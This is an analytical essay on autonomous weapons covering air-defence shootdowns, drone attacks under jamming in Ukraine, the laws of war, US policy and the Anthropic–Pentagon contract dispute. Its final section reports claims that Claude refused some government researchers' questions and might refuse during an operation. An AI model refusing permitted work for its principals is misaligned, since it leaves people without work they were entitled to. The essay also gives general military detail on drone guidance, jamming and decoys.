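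Small drones fly slowly, so a rule based on speed and course may not distinguish an attacking drone from a friendly one or a bird. Bode and Watts quote the manufacturer of the Crotale, a French air defence system, as saying that radar shows only that something is flying, while an infrared camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. A learned detector could help interpret such images. But because drones are slower, a person often has time to look at the images too, unless the drones arrive in very large numbers.

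Human Rights Watch's answer to the missile defence argument depends partly on definitions. It says "automatic" systems, which carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, could stop missiles as effectively as "fully autonomous" ones and more predictably. It would therefore ban the autonomous systems and keep automatic missile defences. Under the ICRC's definition, however, an automatic weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is autonomous, and a technical expert at the ICRC's meeting saw no difference between the two terms. Human Rights Watch's preference for simple, predictable machines is sensible, but it hasn't found a way to stop a salvo of rockets with a human deciding on each one.

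### Munitions and people

Destroying a shell in flight is also morally different from killing a person, because a shell cannot surrender or turn out to be a civilian. If C-RAM fires at a harmless piece of metal, it usually just wastes some ammunition, whereas a sentry gun that makes the same kind of mistake kills someone. Such mistakes are also more likely with people, since few harmless objects resemble a mortar round, while an armed fighter and a farmer with a tool may look much the same to a sensor. People on foot also approach slowly enough for a human to decide whether to fire. The case for letting a machine attack munitions therefore gives almost no support to letting it attack people.

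Human Rights Watch doubts that militaries would respect this distinction. It rejects exceptions for narrow uses, including intercepting rockets, arguing that armies rarely confine a weapon to the cases that justified it. Its example is cluster munitions. Their defenders imagined attacks on isolated targets in deserts, but armies used them widely in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The worry is reasonable, particularly for sentry guns, since according to the ICRC's background paper a software change might be enough to let some of them attack without authorisation. But it is a reason to restrict what a defence may fire at, not to ban autonomous interception, because soldiers would still have only 17 seconds before the rockets arrived.

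Aircraft are the difficult case because they can approach quickly and carry missiles but also have people inside. The same air defences often have to deal with both aircraft and missiles.

### Two friendly jets and an airliner

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members. Bode and Watts report that these were two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation, or 18 per cent. There was nearly a third case when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took this for an enemy threat and attacked the battery.

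The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were broader than necessary because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew checked for an electronic signal that would identify the object as friendly, received none and fired. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

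So a person did decide to shoot down the Tornado, and had six times as long to decide as the operator in the rocket example. The extra time helped little because everything on the screen supported the same conclusion. The Army already knew that the classification was unreliable, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises, so a crew that knew about these problems might have waited.

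The captain of the USS Vincennes had even longer to decide. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the ship fired at 10:51. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter while they were fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings seemed to confirm this, though its pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

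Crew members also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. Bode and Watts trace this mistake at least partly to how the Aegis system displayed information. The computer had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. Nobody senior double-checked the altitude, which the system was displaying correctly. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists recognised its civilian signal at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

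Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, since identifying the type of aircraft was a job for people. They thought stress had probably contributed to the error. People made the fatal decision, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the disaster is poor evidence either for or against letting machines fire.

### What is left for the operator

Bode and Watts, who study international relations, catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined the operators' role in several fatal mistakes. They infer that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. The remaining job is small but extremely hard, because an operator may watch for hours while nothing happens, then have seconds to judge whether the machine is wrong, often with only the machine's own display to go by. Bode and Watts think the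 resulting human control can be meaningless. They want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its choices.

Their most extreme example is the Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020 and killed 176 people. Iran was expecting an American attack. By the Iranian commander's account, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. It is uncertain how much the system did automatically.

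Experts on these weapons have similar worries. Hawley (2017), who led the US Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the shootdowns, warns in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that the tasks automation leaves to people are hard to prepare for and perform. Scharre told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 per cent of the time "and then leap in". Laboratory studies of automation bias support these worries in cases where people cannot check the machine's answer.

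Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their work cannot show how often supervision fails or how often an operator quietly prevents a mistake. They also attribute opposite errors to the same cause, the difficulty of working with complex automation. The Patriot crew trusted the machine too much, while the Vincennes crew overlooked a correct reading. The explanation may be right, but it is hard to imagine an accident with such a system that would count against it.

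Better design and training might prevent some of these failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames decisions made long before the shootdowns, when the Patriot's software contractors had too little contact with the soldiers who would use it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. After 1988, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign the Aegis displays. The Army was so confident in Patriot's automatic mode after the first Gulf War that it reduced its operators' training.

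### Lives saved and lives lost

Defenders of these systems reply that a fair account must also include the people who would have died without them. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The ship had been observing the jet for an hour, and the captain had chosen not to engage it. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to fire, which helped cause the opposite error on the Vincennes. But an hour was ample time for a person to decide whether to engage the jet, so automatic defence could have made a difference only after the missiles were in the air.

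A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that Iron Dome, Israel's anti-rocket system, had stopped almost 90 per cent of its targets, although it had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Such figures need checking. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A later congressional report put its success at less than 9 per cent. The dispute was partly over what counted as an interception, since officials had included cases where a Patriot exploded near a Scud without destroying it.

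Adding a human decision can also remove most of the protection. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley, whom Bode and Watts cite, says the rule "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles left too little time to ask. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a ship's self-defence at machine speed can also work less well with a person in the loop.

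Suppose an enemy fires 100 rockets at a base during a campaign, and every two that land kill one person. If automatic defences stop 80 and defences that need approval for each shot stop 40, automation saves 20 more lives. Wrongly shooting down a two-seat jet kills two people, so automation still saves lives overall if it causes fewer than ten extra mistakes like this. Shooting down one airliner with 290 people on board would kill more people than automation saves in 14 such campaigns. Many people would also give more weight to the passengers' lives, because they never agreed to take part in a war.

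Commanders can act on this difference by letting the machine fire only at objects too fast or too small to be an airliner, and requiring a person to decide on everything else. The captain of the Vincennes had four minutes, so he could still have defended his ship under this rule. The rule would not reliably have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system classified the jet as a missile. The Patriot crew needed narrower criteria and a working way to identify friendly aircraft more than another person to approve the shot.

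## Do jammed communications make autonomous attack necessary?

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can decide from a distance whether to attack, but only while the drone can send pictures back and receive commands. In Ukraine, the radio links that carry these signals fail so often that both armies have looked for ways to attack without them. Most of the methods in use still let a person choose the target.

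### How a drone loses its pilot

The usual attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives. Its pilot watches live video from its camera and steers it into the target. One radio signal carries the video to the pilot and another carries commands to the drone.

Contact is most likely to fail at the end of the flight, when the drone descends. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the Earth block them. If the pilot's antenna is *h*₁ metres above smooth ground and the drone is *h*₂ metres above it, the greatest distance between them in kilometres is about

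4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

An operator with an antenna 4 metres up can stay in contact with a drone 49 kilometres away if it is flying at 100 metres, but only 12 kilometres away if it is flying at 1 metre. A drone diving at a trench 20 kilometres away loses contact about 8 metres above the ground, or much sooner if trees are in the way. A second drone can relay the signal from above. Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), notes that such relays are not always available or reliable.

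Jamming makes this worse by broadcasting on the drone's frequency to drown out the pilot's commands. According to Bondar, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Even a weak jammer near the target has a great advantage, because signal strength falls with the square of the distance. When the drone is 200 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal arrives 2,500 times stronger if both transmit with equal power.

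A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. If it holds its course, it may still hit a bunker, but a lorry moving at 50 kilometres an hour will have travelled 150 metres in that time.

Armies in Ukraine have responded in three ways.

| Response | Who selects the target | When |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The pilot | In flight, before losing contact |
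| Fibre-optic control | The pilot | In flight, with the option to turn away until impact |
| Autonomous search and attack | Software, within an area and a set of target types that people chose | In flight, without contact |

### Locking on before the link fails

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears in the video and then locks on to it. Software on the drone finds the same object in each new frame and steers towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told Bondar that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. Bondar reports that drones in combat can now recognise and lock on to targets from about 1 kilometre on average, up from 300 metres. A pilot can therefore often lock on before the drone gets within range of a portable jammer.

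*Ukranian Drones*, apparently a copy of a New York Times report, describes a pilot called Lipa sending a Bumblebee drone at a building. He flipped a switch to hand control to the drone, which lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall, where piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers.

The same method helps when nobody is jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the Hornet, a longer-range drone, connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, which can lose its satellite link in a steep dive. The drone then continues towards the target its operator marked. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which relayed the interview in August 2026, he also said that all systems now on the battlefield largely keep a person in the loop. A National Guard programmer quoted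 in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called the current stage "task-level autonomy".

Manufacturers' claims about moving targets warrant more caution. The makers of two Ukrainian systems claim top target speeds of 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that such drones could not yet hit moving lorries. The Russian company ZALA says its Lancet drone has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage for CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) thought a person had probably steered the final approach.

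### How many drones does one hit take?

Bondar reports that guidance raises the share of attacks that hit from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, each hit takes an average of about 6.7 drones without guidance and 1.3 with it.

These percentages come from interviews, not from a count of flights. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of the companies sell the guidance. The starting figure also depends on the pilot. Bondar's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots typically hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that guidance raises the hit rate from that same 30 to 50 per cent to around 80 per cent. A rise from 40 to 80 per cent cuts the average number of drones needed per hit from 2.5 to 1.25, which is a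 twofold gain instead of a fivefold one. Guided drones also tend to hit somewhere on a tank rather than its weakest point, so a hit doesn't always destroy the tank.

Bondar defines this kind of guidance as taking over once the drone is within visual range and the operator has confirmed the target. A military can therefore achieve the full gain she reports, from 6.7 drones per hit to 1.3, without ever letting software choose a target. If autonomous selection then raised the hit rate from 75 per cent to 100, the number of drones per hit would fall only from 1.3 to 1.

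However, this limit applies only if the 75 per cent is a share of all drones launched. If it is a share of only those whose pilots locked on, it leaves out drones that lost contact earlier. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 lose contact before their pilots find anything, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate for all drones launched is then 45 per cent, or 2.2 drones per hit. If the 40 lost drones could search by themselves and half of them hit a real target, the total would rise to 65 hits, or 1.5 drones per hit. Those 20 extra hits would require the machine to select targets. Wide-area jamming would increase their number, because more drones would lose contact early.

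Ukraine could greatly expand its use of terminal guidance first. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have such guidance, and called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". The gain would be smaller for a fixed number of drones. If half hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest hit 15 per cent of the time, the average would be 45 per cent, three times the rate if all hit 15 per cent of the time.

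### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a fibre behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio jammers and hills cannot block them. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away if a civilian walks into view. This gives the pilot more control than terminal guidance does, because a drone that has locked onto a target and lost contact will finish its attack.

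A fibre-optic drone cannot fly farther than its fibre reaches, the spool takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot for the whole flight.

Whether a fibre-optic drone is worth its price depends on how well the alternatives work. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, so each hit costs about $3,300. If a $100 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs $800. A fibre-optic drone that hits half the time costs less per hit than the plain drone if its price is below about $1,670, but it would have to cost less than $400 to beat the guided one. Fibre compares better if the claims for guidance are inflated, or if jamming begins so far from the target that pilots never lock on to it.

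### Drones that search for their own targets

Evidence of fully autonomous attacks is thin, partly because a drone without a link sends back no record of what it did.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that in a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten drones flew to a stretch of the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they looked for targets and attacked them. The test became public only in June 2026. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. There was apparently no video of the attack. *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) says that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the testers concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. That part of the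 front was heavily contested, so something else could have killed them.

The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and nobody has reported a repeat. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic thought the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people could also explain the lack of reported repeats.

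The evidence about Russia is stronger. CSIS concluded in 2026 that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts needed for operator control. The drones appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Frontliner's *Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026).

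The best-documented attack took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators consider the attack autonomous. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Molniya drones the investigators examined had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer from the fatal drone held unencrypted images of the terrain and code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

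Almost all of this comes from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but the wreckage of the fatal drone did not appear in the article. Even so, the missing antennas and the radio silence support the same conclusion.

Investigators think an operator programmed the drone before launch to fly to this petrol station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Jamming did not require the software to choose the tank, because the tanks at a petrol station do not move and an analyst could have marked them on a satellite image beforehand.

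The evidence for other autonomous weapons is weaker still. Frontliner writes that Russia's Geran-4, a long-range drone unveiled in 2026, finds and strikes targets on its own. But Beskrestnov said in September that it was only "a question of time" before Shaheds, the family of drones that Russia calls Geran, used AI to identify targets. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. No deaths from the Crimea attacks had been reported by late August.

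### When locking on is not enough

Many long-range drones attack buildings, which planners can select before launch. Supporters of further autonomy nevertheless point to long flights beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable or an ordinary radio. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes how Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored pictures when Ukraine jams satellite navigation, which helps them find their way but does not select their targets. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and Bondar found that operators mostly steered its final approach by hand. One operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away.

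Vehicles far behind the front are a harder case, because nobody knows before launch where they will be. But a satellite link can keep a person involved even at that range. France 24 analysed 13 videos of Hornet strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres from the front, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Units choose which videos to publish, so this proportion may not be typical, but the strikes show that long range alone does not require a machine to choose the target.

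Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is a better argument for automation than jamming. Bondar describes removing soldiers from direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central aim, because Russia has far more soldiers. A representative of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics said that autonomy also lets one operator control more drones. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reports, citing the defence ministry, that developers have automated up to 95 per cent of the process of intercepting enemy drones, and that the operator only chooses the target.

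Much of this saving comes from automating the flight. If a drone flies for 20 minutes but needs its operator for only two, to find and lock a target, one person can handle ten drones by staggering their launches. An operator who steers each drone all the way can handle only one in that time. Software that selects targets would remove the remaining two minutes of operator time as well, which matters if 50 drones must arrive together, because the army would otherwise need 50 operators at once. Bondar found that learning to use the automatic functions takes less than a day, so an army might find extra operators for a planned attack, though probably not for every attack.

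Large coordinated groups were still rare. Bondar knew only of small Ukrainian experiments in 2025. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted an aircraft that would manage up to ten smaller drones, but CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm.

The strongest case for autonomous attack under jamming involves moving targets. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a missile launcher, the link fails, and the launcher drives under trees. If three vehicles then come out, the drone must select one itself or abandon the attack. The link may also fail before the pilot has seen any vehicle. A relay might restore the link, or another drone might arrive in time, but sometimes neither will, and then only a drone that can select its own target can carry out the attack.

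Abandoning an attack because of jamming usually does less harm than failing to intercept a rocket, which may kill the people under it. A lost drone costs a few hundred dollars, and the army can often try again. If the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, however, there may be no second chance. Autonomous target selection is therefore necessary only for targets that are mobile, urgent and impossible to reach with a working link.

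A poor link may also be enough for a person to decide on an attack. Live video needs a continuous connection, but a drone could climb to regain contact, send one still picture and wait for a yes or no. ARI, which wants Congress to legislate on autonomous weapons, quotes Scharre's point that people can authorise a weapon's targets without steering it. A picture a few seconds old is risky to rely on when the target is a fast-moving vehicle, but a person could still notice an ambulance in it.

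### Out of contact

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* calls lost communications the strongest military case for removing people from the immediate decision. A drone that can act alone continues its mission, while one that depends on its operator may become useless. But a drone that cannot receive permission to attack also cannot receive an order to stop. ARI says the arguments for and against autonomy here are "built from the same set of facts".

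Terminal guidance has the same weakness for a shorter time. A drone that locks on from 1 kilometre away at 100 kilometres an hour flies for 36 seconds towards something its pilot has seen. A drone that searches for ten minutes may attack something that nobody has seen, in an area that has changed since launch. Commanders can reduce the danger by limiting the area, the search time and the types of target, but they still cannot tell the drone that their own troops have advanced or that a family has driven into the area.

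A detector's errors in unfamiliar surroundings also matter more when a drone is out of contact. ARI notes that Maven's image recognition at first relied on data from the Middle East and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until engineers added pictures from there. An analyst can notice such a problem and stop using the software, but no analyst is checking the detections of a drone out of contact. The drone therefore attacks on false alerts, which make up a larger share of its alerts when few of the objects it sees are real targets.

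The enemy can cause these errors on purpose. ARI describes an experiment in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit. Ordinary decoys may be enough to cause them. If five tanks stand among 15 dummies that the software cannot tell apart from them, a drone that hits its chosen object 75 per cent of the time hits a real tank only about 19 per cent of the time. Each real hit then takes 5.3 drones, not far below the 6.7 needed without guidance. Decoys fool pilots as well, but a pilot can look from another side or check pictures from a scout drone. Bondar reports that AI software can recognize some decoys that deceive people, if engineers keep retraining it on new examples.

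That retraining requires knowing which attacks went wrong. Mako warns that autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to investigate whether an attack was lawful. Without those records, it is also hard for the army to find out how well its weapon works. In the Chasiv Yar test, the piloted drones that came afterwards could look for bodies but could not show how many of the ten drones had hit a soldier, a wreck or nothing.

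## What do law, military policy and AI companies require of the human decision?

Even if a military needs a weapon that selects its own targets, it may not be allowed to use one. The laws of war, the military's own policy and its contracts with software suppliers can all restrict the use of such weapons, and they differ on how much a person must decide.

### Three duties in attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

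- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

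Suppose a missile launcher has stopped beside a bus. The first duty requires staff to establish that the vehicle is a launcher. Software can help with this because it is largely what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prediction. Proportionality also takes judgement, because somebody must weigh destroying the launcher against the lives of the passengers, and the protocol gives no formula for doing so. A feasible precaution might be to wait two minutes for the bus to leave.

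### Must a person carry out these duties?

In 2019 the ICRC said that the law of armed conflict requires "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, as quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020). The ICRC adds that AI systems must allow combatants to make these judgements, whether the software is part of a weapon or only supports decisions.

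Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not say that a human must perform it, and that a future weapon might do it at least as well as a person. He also points out that states have never agreed that the law requires a person to select targets. Britain, for example, told the UN talks in 2019 that human control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life, and that focusing only on the critical functions is unlikely to be enough. It also said that weapons that cannot meet existing legal standards will remain unlawful to use.

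The treaty's wording partly supports the ICRC, since in 1977 "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could only have been people. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also planned and decided upon an attack, and the wording doesn't settle whether the commander must know which vehicle the weapon will hit. The disagreement among states that Jensen points to is good evidence that they have not adopted a new prohibition, but it doesn't show that the ICRC has misread the existing duties. His argument also depends on how well the weapon performs. A weapon that struck 111 wrong objects for each real target, as in the earlier example, would fail his test too.

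The word "feasible" makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Suppose 5 of every 100 vehicles that software labels as launchers are something else, and a person would catch 3 of those 5 with a two-minute check. If the vehicle will stay in view for another 15 minutes, a commander who skips the check can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target, even if Jensen is right that the law never requires a human as such. Nobody can make the same check on a rocket that lands in 17 seconds. If reviewers introduced more errors than they caught, the duty might even favour relying on the software. On this reading, the law requires a human check whenever there is time for one and it would reduce errors.

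### Heller's defence of autonomous weapons

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, goes further than Jensen. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people do these things badly, especially in combat. He therefore thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

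The Vincennes crew, who reported that a climbing airliner was descending, illustrate Heller's point. But Heller compares today's soldiers with the machines he expects in the future, which is close to the mistake he finds in his opponents. The fair comparison for a commander today is between the available weapons and the available people, including people who use software to check their own work.

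Heller also answers a moral objection from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used. Heller replies that autonomous weapons decide nothing, because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. When such a weapon kills, the people who chose what kinds of person or object it would attack have decided to kill. This usefully corrects talk of machines making life-and-death decisions, and it identifies somebody to hold responsible. Heyns could still reply that deciding to attack a kind of target is different from deciding to attack a particular person, who may be trying to surrender.

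Heller proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want for each weapon. The important human judgement would come when people approve a weapon for use. Certification can work well if conditions in battle resemble those in the tests, but it offers less protection if snow, decoys or a new type of vehicle makes the tests a poor guide.

The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that democracies may go to war more readily if machines reduce their casualties. He adds that weapons that spared civilians would have the same effect, but notes that most weapons of the past century made war easier in this way. The objection would also apply to remote-controlled robots that carry supplies or rescue the wounded, so it isn't specific to autonomy in critical functions.

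### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define which levels are appropriate or require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts from these approvals supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The case for autonomy is most convincing for roughly these defences.

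This policy may already be changing. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

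The Joint Chiefs had also revised their targeting doctrine in April. The latest public edition is still the one from 2018, but Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries their report, says the doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

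The official doctrine repeats the argument from competition, but as a claim about what may happen in the future. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

In June 2026, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this seems to conflict with the Phalanx, which autonomously selects and strikes targets. The official may have meant only machine learning, since older defences follow rules that engineers wrote. If so, the official was saying that the Pentagon did not yet use machine learning to select or strike targets autonomously, which its doctrine says it may have to do.

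Congress could turn such assurances into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed an AI Guardrails Act, and a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules are not binding until both chambers pass them and they become law. Until then, the Pentagon can loosen its own directive without asking Congress.

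### Intelligence without an analyst

A person can make the final decision while machines do everything before it. Whitworth, the former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven would send commanders intelligence generated entirely by machines. No analyst would need to write or check it before commanders received it.

The commander would still decide whether to attack, but would also become the first person able to notice a mistake. Suppose a report cites three sources that identify a building as a headquarters. An analyst who had handled those sources might know that two of them repeat the third. A commander who sees only the finished report could learn this only if the software shows where each claim came from and somebody has time to look. A commander who decides without looking leaves the duty to verify the target to the software.

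Machine-generated reports may be harmless for routine work, such as counting ships in daily satellite photographs of a port, where people can check how accurate the software has been. They are much riskier when they are the main reason for a strike. The ICRC's view that decision-support software must leave combatants able to make the legal judgements would apply here, though the ICRC doesn't specify how much time or how many sources they need.

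### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public dispute over the human decision has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then sought access to Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons.

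Anthropic's stated reason for the second exception was reliability. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its February 2026 statement that "today's frontier AI models" are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. This objection applies only to present models and leaves open whether such weapons may one day be necessary.

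The Pentagon's case was mainly about who sets the limits. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That restriction is much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic described. In court, the government also warned that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

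Neither of these arguments is that a machine must decide on attacks now. By its own account, the Pentagon was not using AI this way but insisted on the freedom to do so. That can be reasonable, since a military may not want a company's terms to bind it in a future war, but it is not evidence that the use is necessary.

There is little reason to use a model like Claude in the situations where autonomy is most plausibly necessary. Rocket defences can work without machine learning, and a drone that has lost contact cannot reach a large model in a distant data centre. Such a model might be more useful for coordinating many drones at once.

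On 27 February, after the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

In August, a federal judge in California rejected one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found it to be unlawful retaliation and did not think Anthropic's products were a meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe, the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its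 terms. They held that the law behind this designation, unlike the one in the California case, does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The judges were deciding whether Hegseth had reasonable grounds to see a risk, and they still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Their ruling therefore has little bearing on whether autonomous strikes are safe or necessary.

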